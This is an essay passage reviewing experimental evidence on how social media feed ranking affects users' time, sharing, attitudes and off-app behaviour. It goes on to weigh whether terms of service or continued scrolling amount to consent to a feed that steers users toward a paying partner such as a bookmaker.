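On either view, the average effect is a poor guide to what a feed could achieve. A government that sends one letter to a whole country may find that it has no effect, but the operator of the betting feed could A/B test 50 nudges on small groups of users and keep the few that bring in more accounts.

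## What feeds in use have been shown to change

Platforms and academics have run randomised experiments on working feeds since at least 2010, some with millions of people. They have measured how long people stay, what they view and share, what they think, and occasionally what they do away from the app. The effects have been clearest on time spent and smallest on behaviour outside the app, which is the behaviour the betting feed would have to change. Most of these experiments changed the feed and measured what happened, and only a few tried to produce a result chosen in advance.

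### Time in the app

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that removed personalised ranking for some people on an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Two million randomly chosen people got posts drawn at random, while a comparison group of six million kept the usual ranking. According to an earlier draft (Kalra, 2024), the experiment replaced the numbers representing each user's tastes with random numbers scattered around the average user's. The analysis covers only active users who had chosen Hindi, about 232,000 people in that draft.

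Over a month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time in the app, or about five minutes less per day. They viewed 14% fewer posts, so they must have spent roughly a quarter less time on each one. After the first month, they were 20% more likely than the comparison group to have left.

The 35% shows that ranking matters a great deal to the operator, but it combines two effects. Ranking helps people find things they like, and it may also keep them longer than they would choose to stay. A library that shuffled its shelves would lose readers too, so losing users when ranking is removed does not by itself show that the ranking manipulated them.

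Kalra estimated that random feeds for everyone would have cost the app only $45,817 in advertising revenue in the first month, based on the price of a single advertising campaign. At $100 per account, the betting feed would earn as much from about 460 new accounts. An operator paid when users do a particular thing, such as open an account, may therefore have much more to gain from steering than one paid for views.

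Removing ranking had a smaller but still substantial effect on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, from October to December 2020 (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the newest-first feed spent 37% more, which is about 21% less time than the ranked-feed group. The volunteers were evidently heavy users, so the effect may differ for other people.

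### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

The temporary campaign in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* is a rare case in which a platform picked a behaviour and used its feed to encourage it. The behaviour was going to bed. In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the app then changed the ranking formula for these clips:

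score = usual score + *b*, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user has been served one reminder

The constant *b* was a small bonus whose size the app kept secret. It could add at most one clip to a feed of about 400 videos a day, and it often added none. During the campaign week, 18.5% of the people eligible for the bonus got a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others.

In a comparison of 100,000 people from each group, those eligible for the bonus used the app 14.75% *more* between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, which is typical there, the overall increase is a little over two minutes a day. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign ended. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

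The researchers think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The reminders produced the reactions the system had lacked, and it changed its recommendations. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, videos about games took up a 3.9% larger share of these users' feeds than of other people's, and videos about books a 2.4% smaller share. These are relative changes, so games went from about 3.9% of the feed to 4.1%.

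The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but why it did so is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games, anime or sport, which is odd if celebrity videos were what the system had discovered. The mix of videos could also have changed because people were watching at different hours. The researchers calculate that a reminder nearly doubled night use among people who saw one because of the bonus. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, and the calculation assumes that the bonus affected people only by showing them the clip.

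The app used its feed to pursue a target behaviour, but it stated its purpose in the videos, and users did the opposite of what it had publicly asked. The app didn't lose by this, because its income from adverts, gifts to live-streamers and shopping depends on use, and the researchers describe total engagement as its central business measure. The experiment shows that a tiny change to a feed can alter behaviour for weeks, though it doesn't show that an operator can choose the direction. However, an operator that wanted more night use and had seen these results could now boost the same clips on purpose.

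### What people view and share

Changing the ranking changes what people see, sometimes in unexpected ways. When Guess and colleagues switched Facebook users to a feed with the newest posts first, political content rose by 15.2%. Content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed, and uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2%. Facebook's usual ranking had therefore been showing people less content from untrustworthy sources, but more uncivil posts, than the newest-first feed did. In another experiment from the same project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which cut political news by more than half and reduced clicks on posts from partisan news sources.

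Sharing is better evidence of steering than viewing is, because people have to decide to share. Kalra studied posts that a Google tool had classed as abusive, or "toxic". Among political and religious posts, 93% of the toxic ones were anti-Muslim. The random feed led people to view 27% fewer toxic posts and share 20% fewer, but they were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

The averages combine two groups that responded very differently. People who had seen the most toxic posts before the experiment, 38 a month, saw 49% fewer with the random feed and shared 34% fewer. People who had seen the fewest went from seeing about 10 a month to 13, but did not share more. Using a model meant to separate the effect of exposure from people's existing tastes, Kalra estimates that a 1% fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces the sharing of them by only 0.16%.

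This null result suggests that people don't necessarily do more of whatever a feed shows them. If the betting feed only added a few more betting clips a month to everyone's feed, it might have little effect. However, the random feed wasn't designed to persuade anyone. The betting feed would look for the people most likely to respond, choose the most effective posts and put them in a useful order, none of which the random feed did.

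### Attitudes

The best-known evidence on attitudes comes from the project with Meta during the 2020 election. The newest-first feed had no significant effect on how far apart people were on political issues, how much they knew about politics, or how much they disliked the other side (affective polarisation). Removing reshared posts also had no significant effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, but it reduced people's knowledge of the news.

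*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a third experiment, whose leaders included Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist who told The Verge that persuasion is very difficult. The median American user got 50.4% of their content from sources that shared their politics. The researchers reduced this share for some participants, who didn't know which group they were in. The reduction had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, the extremity of people's views, their opinions of the candidates, or their belief in false claims. The participants used Facebook more than most people, so the researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's adult users.

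These studies made large changes to the feeds of thousands of people for three months, so their null results are some evidence against an effect. Kalra's survey of about 8,000 people in India also found no difference in political attitudes between the random and ranked feeds. The survey was precise enough to rule out a change of five percentage points, although few of the people invited replied.

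But all these experiments took something away from people who already had it. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the Meta project, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed, but suggested one reason might be that the platforms had already been around for so long. If a feed has most of its influence in the first months, switching off the ranking years later might not undo it.

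*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between this feed and a newest-first feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to keep to a randomly assigned setting for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

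| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a less favourable view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the opposing party.

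Posts the researchers collected from some participants' feeds suggest a reason for the difference. Compared with the newest-first feed, X's ranking showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts could then appear in either feed. By the end, their newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't make anyone unfollow an account, which could also explain why the Meta experiments found nothing.

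There is another possible explanation. People who had chosen the newest-first feed were a minority who had rejected X's default setting, and they may respond differently to ranking than other users. Gauthier and colleagues checked that differences in age, education and similar traits didn't account for the result, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The estimates are also imprecise because only about 1,200 participants started on the newest-first feed. The true effect on views of the Trump investigations could plausibly be from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

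The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X wanted these shifts. Posts in the ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the newest-first feed, so the political slant may have been a by-product of ranking for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. A shift that nobody chose would be closer to user tampering or an ordinary side effect than to the hypothetical recommender. Even if somebody did choose it, holding an opinion about Ukraine isn't behaviour that earns the operator money.

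Researchers have also deliberately changed a political attitude, affective polarisation, by reordering feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of American X users, moving up or down the posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The study had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Neither Meta's newest-first feed nor X's own ranking had changed affective polarisation.

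One likely reason Piccardi and colleagues found an effect when studies of broader changes did not is that they moved only the posts they had reason to think would affect how people felt about opponents. Replacing a whole ranking system changes thousands of things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. The hypothetical recommender would be targeted in the same way as Piccardi and colleagues' intervention, so the null results for broad changes are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. However, changing how someone feels about a political party is very different from getting them to open a betting account.

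### Acts outside the app

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tried to get its users to vote. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. Nearly all adults in the United States who opened Facebook that day saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places and had an "I Voted" button. It also showed the faces of up to six friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 randomly chosen people got the message without the faces, and another 613,000 got no message.

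The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records, so they didn't have to rely on people's own reports. The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or about one extra voter for every 250 people, while the message without faces had no effect. People also became more likely to vote when a close friend had received the message with faces. Bond and colleagues estimate that it produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

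Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, testing the banner above the feed separately from the stories among ordinary posts that named friends who had voted. They matched about 15 million people to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both the banner and the stories and 73.91% among people assigned to neither, a difference that could easily have been chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 made the comparison more precise and gave an estimated effect of 0.24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44.

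Estimated separately, the banner's effect was 0.12 points and the feed stories' was 0.10, and neither was statistically significant. The banner had a detectable effect on close friends, but the feed stories did not. The evidence is therefore weakest for the feed stories, which looked most like ordinary recommendations.

Both main results only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, but they are in the same direction and of similar size. Together they are the best evidence here that a platform can get people to do something it chose in advance, and to do it off the platform, by changing what it shows them. This meets the first condition for the hypothetical recommender and part of the second, but none of the others. Facebook showed everyone in a group much the same message and did not learn from each person's responses what to try next. No one paid it for each vote, and it stated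 its purpose openly in the message.

The effect was also small. At a turnout of about 74%, a rise of 0.24 percentage points multiplies the odds of voting by roughly 1.013. If the betting feed multiplied the odds of opening an account by the same amount, it would add about 63 accounts per million users instead of 3,000. But this estimate is based on a message shown on only one day.

The Meta project's three experiments also had no notable effect on what people did off the platform, although none was designed to get people to do anything in particular.

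### Why outsiders can rarely test for steering

The operator of the betting feed could test for steering by removing the bookmaker's fee from the reward for a random half of its users and comparing how many accounts each half opens. An outsider would find almost every part of that test difficult.

Outside researchers working without X's help can't change what its recommender system is trained to maximise, because that is set inside the company's software. They have found two partial ways round this. Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two settings that X offered, while Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts. A platform can also alter its algorithm in the middle of a study without telling anyone.

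Bond and colleagues could check who had actually voted because some American states publish voting records. No public register lists who has opened a betting account, so a researcher would need the bookmaker's data or would have to trust survey answers.

Studies also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.8%, a study needs about 11,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.52%, which matches the estimate Nyhan cited for one political advert, takes about two million per group. Gauthier and colleagues had fewer than 5,000 participants in total, and had to pay them. A study of that size could easily miss steering by the betting feed, even if it earned the operator a good deal of money.

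The need for informed consent also makes the hypothetical recommender harder to test. Participants in the X experiment gave informed consent, as academic research usually requires, but people who know their feed is being studied may pay more attention to it than the recommender's users, who would not know they were being steered. Kalra avoided this problem because the app treated acceptance of its terms of service as consent and users were unaware of the experiment, an approach available only to researchers working with the platform.

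Cooperation between a platform and academics can produce very good research. Meta agreed to reject study designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But the academics got platform-wide data only in aggregated form, and the project went ahead because researchers inside Meta had started it. A company secretly steering its users towards a bookmaker would have little reason to offer the same terms.

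## Consent, and whether continued use counts as consent

The Indian app that Kalra studied treated acceptance of its terms of service as consent to the experiment. The operator of the betting feed could make the same claim and add that users agree again every time they open the app and keep scrolling. If users have consented, the steering may be permissible, because consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong someone. A patient's agreement, for example, allows a surgeon to perform an operation that would be assault if done against the patient's will.

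### What valid consent requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person who consents agrees to let someone do a particular thing to them, under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer has agreed to a medical examination. The doctor can't rely on that agreement to touch him for any other reason.

Besides being adequately informed, the person must meet four conditions for their consent to be valid:

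- *Capacity*: they can think the decision through and act on the result.
- *Voluntariness*: nobody has forced or improperly pressured them into agreeing.
- *A specific object*: they have agreed to this act, and not merely to something.
- *Freedom to withdraw*: they can change their mind, and their earlier agreement then no longer counts.

*The Belmont Report*, a US national commission's 1979 statement of principles for research on people, distinguishes two ways agreement can fail to be voluntary. Coercion is an open threat of harm made to get someone to comply. Undue influence works through an improper offer, such as an excessive payment.

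The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits the requirement for consent to substantial interventions in a person's body or private sphere, and suggests that a doctor may look at a mole on a patient's cheek from across the desk without asking. Shops also arrange their windows without asking shoppers. An operator could plausibly argue that choosing a single video is just as trivial. The argument is much less plausible when a system uses records of a man's reactions to pick hundreds of videos to get him to open a betting account, where he may lose money.

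### Terms of service, children and platforms that are hard to avoid

Few people read terms of service, but that alone doesn't make their agreement invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view that the quality of a choice matters less than whether the person had a fair opportunity to choose well. A patient who ignores a clear explanation can't easily blame the doctor afterwards. Bromwich and Millum (2013) similarly hold that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything they should have been told.

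Accepting the terms supports the operator's claim of consent only if the terms describe the steering. Someone who read all of the betting app's terms would learn that it personalises the feed, but would find no mention of betting. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires people to understand what they are authorising, even if they are competent and nobody is pressuring them. A clause that lets the operator "optimise the feed" covers the language app, the betting feed and ordinary personalisation, so accepting it is weak evidence of agreement to any one of them.

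Like operators, many doctors mistake the paperwork for the agreement. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia entry on medical ethics, cites polls in which most American doctors took informed consent to mean either a signed form or giving patients information.

Terms of service also make it hard to withdraw consent. A patient can refuse one drug and keep her doctor, but a user of the betting feed who wants to refuse the steering has to delete the app, because the operator doesn't offer the football clips without the steering.

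Children may lack the capacity to consent. *The Belmont Report* treats the capacity for self-determination as maturing over time, and calls for more protection where the risk of harm is greater. On this view, a 14-year-old might be able to agree to a feed of dance videos but not to one that steers her towards spending money. Asking for her date of birth doesn't test whether she can judge either feed.

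One remedy is to ask a parent to consent on the child's behalf. For people who can't consent for themselves, *The Belmont Report* recommends choosing someone who understands their situation and will act in their interest. That person should also be able to watch the research as it goes on and withdraw the participant if necessary. A parent who approves an app at the start can't do this in practice, because the feed is different for each user and changes with every reaction. The parent would have to watch it alongside the child for weeks, and even then might see only football and comedy.

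The second condition, voluntariness, is harder to meet when people can hardly avoid a platform. Suppose a youth football club announces training times and arranges lifts only through one app, so a boy who refuses the app's terms misses training. Nobody has threatened him or offered him an improper reward, so neither of the commission's two categories obviously applies. But the commission also discussed prisoners, who may volunteer for research because of the conditions they live in, without an explicit threat. A social network is very different from a prison, but the reasoning partly applies, because refusing can have such bad consequences that agreement is weak evidence of what someone wants.

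The boy accepts the terms as a whole because he needs the app. That need would matter much less if the operator let him refuse the steering and keep the messages. An operator that makes steering a condition of access uses the value of the rest of the app to get users to agree to being steered.

### The Facebook emotion experiment

The best-known dispute about consent to a feed began with an experiment that Facebook ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 to test whether the emotions in friends' posts affect what people post themselves. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

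The experiment covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. For one group, each positive post from a friend had between a 10% and a 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out whenever the feed loaded. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and the experiment didn't affect private messages.

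Removing posts might change people's behaviour regardless of what the posts contain, so each group had its own comparison group, which lost a similar number of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%. The fair comparison for a user losing 10% of positive posts was therefore someone losing 4.68% of all posts, and for a user losing 10% of negative posts, someone losing 2.24%.

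The researchers analysed more than three million posts, written by about 155,000 people in each of the four groups. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of positive or negative words, compared with the matching group.

| Posts the feed left out | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively. The first group also wrote 3.3% less overall, and the second group 0.3% less.

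The effects on mood words were tiny, at most 0.02 standard deviations, or one positive word fewer per thousand. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so this comes to roughly one missing positive word for every five people. Kramer and colleagues argued that even their smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. Word counts are a crude measure of emotion, since "not happy" contains a positive word, and people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different.

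Few of the objections were about the size of the effect. The paper said that software had labelled the posts, so no researcher had read them. It said this was consistent with Facebook's data policy, and that all users accept that policy before opening an account, "constituting informed consent for this research".

That July, the journal, *PNAS*, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, explained how the study had passed review. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers had worked, had decided that its rules on human research didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the federal Common Rule, under which informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. The journal's editors had thought it appropriate to publish the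 paper. Verma did not retract it, but he wrote that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent or allowing people to opt out.

Accepting the data policy fails to meet at least two of the four conditions. Users had agreed to let Facebook use their data, but not to let it hide their friends' good news to see whether they would write more gloomily. They also could not withdraw from an experiment they didn't know about. The defence that nobody had read their posts addresses privacy, but the complaint was about what Facebook had done to people, and it would have applied even if Facebook had kept no records.

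Researchers still rely on similar reasoning. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's testing tools to compare adverts that encouraged people in six countries to get vaccinated against Covid-19. A university ethics board allowed the study without informed consent because Meta gave the researchers only aggregate figures. That seems reasonable for adverts with an open message, but it would be a poor general rule, because the betting feed's operator could also give its bookmaker only aggregate figures.

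When asking for consent first would spoil an experiment, researchers can tell people afterwards. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests this for tests that might be deceptive or manipulative, and recommends that researchers run them on websites they control. It also says that most A/B tests carry very little risk. Telling people afterwards is more respectful than not telling them, but by then they can no longer choose whether to take part.

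### Objecting to the test or to what it tests

Some defenders of such experiments think the public is being inconsistent. Facebook was already choosing which posts to leave out of everyone's feed, and few people demanded a consent form. If a company may give everybody either version of a feed, it seems odd that it needs special permission to give each version to half of its users and compare them.

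*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of this reaction, with 5,873 participants. In the first study, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some participants read that he prints the steps on all doctors' badges, others that he puts up posters, and others that he randomly assigns patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

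In the four experiments where the researchers classified people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that might give them either is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Participants had rated only one option each, so the researchers estimated this comparison by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios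 they reanalysed, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44. They concluded that people object to bad policies, and that the Facebook experiment caused anger because it included one.

In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues replied by asking 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than whichever policy they liked less. About 24% of participants called the test inappropriate but neither policy inappropriate. However, 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

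In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar and two colleagues (2023) found the effect again when they copied an original study, but not reliably in six modified versions. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) object that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. The safest reading is that a sizeable minority of people dislike tests of acceptable policies, at least in some situations, and that this accounts for part of the anger at companies that experiment on users.

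None of this supplies the missing consent. If it is inconsistent to demand consent for a test but not for the policies it compares, people could resolve the inconsistency by demanding it for both. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy. Their argument applies only when both options are acceptable. Facebook users might well have objected if the company had announced that it would permanently hide up to 90% of their friends' cheerful posts. For the betting feed, one option is secret steering, and putting half the users in a comparison group doesn't make it more acceptable for the other half.

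### Whether people agree by scrolling

An operator can still argue that users consent by continuing to use the system. Nobody forces a football fan to watch the next clip, so perhaps each swipe is a small act of agreement.

This argument has become more important as platforms have stopped asking people what they want from their feeds. Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023), in *Taking the Person Seriously*, describe how personalisation moved from ratings and surveys, to recording clicks and dwell time, to using reinforcement learning to control what people encounter. They warn that the last stage could lead to "nonconsensual human behavior modification". Pausing over a video, unlike giving a film five stars, may not be a deliberate message.

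Some silent acts express consent. A man who holds out his arm to a nurse with a syringe has agreed to the injection, because he knows what she is about to do and how she will understand the gesture, and he could pull his arm back. A swipe expresses at most a wish to see another video. The football fan doesn't know that the operator will count it as agreement to a month-long sequence, and he has no gesture for requesting more football without the steering.

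People who say users agree by scrolling may mean that users benefit, since they wouldn't keep watching something they disliked. Economists call this revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The claim is about welfare, and it could be true even if nobody had consented, just as a patient may benefit from an operation she refused. Welfare still matters here, because an operator that leaves its users better off by their own standards has a much better defence than one that doesn't.

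### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why watching something doesn't always mean wanting it. It gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

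Their model splits a user into an impulsive side, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app at all. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side, as long as it still wants more.
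- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead during that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The averages for one visit are then:

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

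In each line, the first term covers the part of the visit that the reflective side wants. The second covers the items the user watches after that, which bring no value and each use up time worth *W*. If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The operator then makes the feed harder to stop watching, for example by choosing clips that end on a cliffhanger, and changes nothing else.

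| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.75 lengthens the average visit from five items to eight, but the user's own valuation of it falls from 5 to 2. The operator sees only the 60% rise in viewing. If the operator instead offered videos that stayed interesting for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.875 with *p* still at 0, the average visit would also reach eight items, but users would value it at 8. An A/B test that counted items would give the same result for both changes.

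If the operator keeps increasing *p* because viewing keeps rising, visits become longest just as the net value falls to zero. A small further increase in *p* makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why very heavy users sometimes delete their accounts without first showing signs of losing interest.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose raising *p* to 0.5 also makes each video better, increasing *v* from 2 to 2.4. The visit is then worth 6 instead of 5, even though it includes one item that the reflective side didn't want. The problem can also arise without greed. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform that is designed only to make its users happy but can't observe whether they are.

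In the row where *p* is 0.75, the user's reflective side wanted five of the eight items. It would be strange to say that she consented to the other three by watching them, because she would have stopped herself if she could. But the operator can reply that she chose to open the app. In the model, she can estimate what a visit will be worth, including the part she will regret, and she opens the app because the total is still positive. Opening the app is therefore a better candidate for consent than scrolling is. Even so, she is choosing only between this feed and no feed, because the operator never offered her the feed worth 5.

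### What it costs to teach a feed to stop

A user who dislikes what a feed shows her could try to retrain it by skipping things. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much of a burden this is for someone with the same two sides. In Shirali's version, the reflective side decides whether to start watching, and the impulsive side decides how long to keep watching.

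The feed can show two kinds of video. Everyone watches the tempting kind for longer, but some users get more out of the other kind. The feed maximises viewing time and has no information about which type each user is. If too few users prefer the other kind to affect what the feed shows by default, one of them can change her own feed only by refusing tempting videos, and she loses the enjoyment each one would have given her.

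Suppose a tempting video is worth 0.8 to her and the other kind is worth 1. Skipping one loses 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later video, so it takes four later videos to break even. In Shirali's terms, she must look ahead more than

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 steps

for the effort to be worthwhile. If the tempting videos were worth 0.95 to her, she would have to look ahead more than 20 steps. If she is less patient than that, her best response is to watch what the feed offers, and she ends up serving its goal of longer viewing. The closer the tempting videos come to being good enough, the less reason she has to resist any one of them.

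A button that lets users register dislike with little effort makes this easier. If the tempting videos hold her attention twice as long and pressing the button lowers her payoff by 0.1, the number of steps falls from five to 3.5. X's "not interested" option, which has a large negative weight, is roughly this kind of signal.

Shirali assumes that users know how much each video is worth to them and that the feed has a complete model of their behaviour, so the figures illustrate the problem rather than measure it. Users would probably find the betting feed harder to retrain. Dropping clips that someone skips helps a feed maximise viewing, but a feed that earns $100 per account can still gain by promoting betting in other ways. If someone skips a tipster, it might wait three days and then show them a comedian.

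### Self-control and unwanted use

Evidence suggests that many real users have conflicting preferences about how much they use social media. In the digital addiction experiment where most participants set themselves binding limits, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their model of habit, but the limits are hard to explain if people always use social media exactly as much as they want. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite experiments that got people to stop using social media. The participants didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier.

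Allcott and colleagues also concluded that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This weakens the reply that users knowingly accept some regret when they open an app, because a user who expects to watch for ten minutes may stay for an hour.

People can also use a platform that they wish didn't exist, even with perfect self-control. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave TikTok for a month while her friends stayed, because she would miss their jokes and plans. She might also pay $20 for everyone on campus, including her, to leave together. Much of the $50 would compensate her for being left out, so it doesn't measure how much she values the app itself. In experiments with American college students, Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists (2023) found that many active users of TikTok and Instagram would prefer a world without the platform. Staying was the best choice open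 to each of these students alone, so their continued use is poor evidence that they accept what the platform does.

### The best case for revealed preference

Operators should still consider what people do. People who are asked what they want to watch may name documentaries because that is the respectable answer. What they actually watch is some evidence of what they want, because watching takes time. Someone who says she wastes her evenings on comedy clips may be repeating what she thinks she ought to feel, and even her considered judgement may be wrong. A tired nurse who watches silly videos for an hour after a night shift may have spent that time well.

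Distrusting people's choices also has drawbacks. If what users watch doesn't show what they want, somebody else has to decide what they want, and that will often be the platform. An operator that overrides users' clicks in the name of their deeper wishes gains considerable power over them. One traditional reason for requiring consent is John Stuart Mill's view that people usually judge their own interests better than others do. Revealed preference rests on much the same respect for their judgement.

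Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes the argument precise. When *p* is 0, the user leaves as soon as she has had enough, and if a higher *q* lengthens her visit, the visit is worth more to her. Even when *p* is higher, she returns the next day only if she expects the visit to be worth her time. Return visits are therefore better evidence than minutes spent that a platform is doing its users some good, which is one reason to welcome the longer-term measures that Pinterest and others have begun to use.

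This is a good defence of a feed that tries to give people what they want, but a much weaker defence of the hypothetical recommender. The football fan's return to the app shows, at most, that he prefers a feed with secret steering to no feed. Nobody has offered him the same football clips without the steering, so we can't tell from his return whether he would prefer them. His decision to open a betting account is even weaker evidence, because the operator chose the videos to produce it. If the feed has also changed his tastes, he may now be pleased with the result, but the operator helped to create the wish it points to.

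An operator that believes people's use of an app reveals what they want could test this with a switch in the app's settings. X lets users choose between two feeds, so such a switch is technically possible. The betting app could keep the same videos and add a setting that controls whether it selects them to get the user to open a betting account. It could leave the setting off by default and count how many users turn it on.

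## Stating the purpose of a recommender

A switch that controls the steering helps users only if they know what it does. The betting app's operator could accurately label it "partner recommendations", but few people would guess that it had anything to do with betting. An operator can also publish a lot about its feed and still omit what its users would most want to know.

### Four things an operator can disclose

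An operator can tell users that their feed is personalised, which signals it uses, what it is optimised for, and what act it is meant to get from them. Suppose the betting app also has deals with a lender and a seller of slimming pills, each of which pays a fee for every new customer. The operator could publish this:

| Subject | What the operator tells users |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | "We choose your videos for you." |
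| Signals | "We use what you watch, skip, like and share, how long you watch, and the time of day." |
| Objective | "We rank videos to earn as much as we can from adverts and partners' fees." |
| Act it wants from this user | Nothing |

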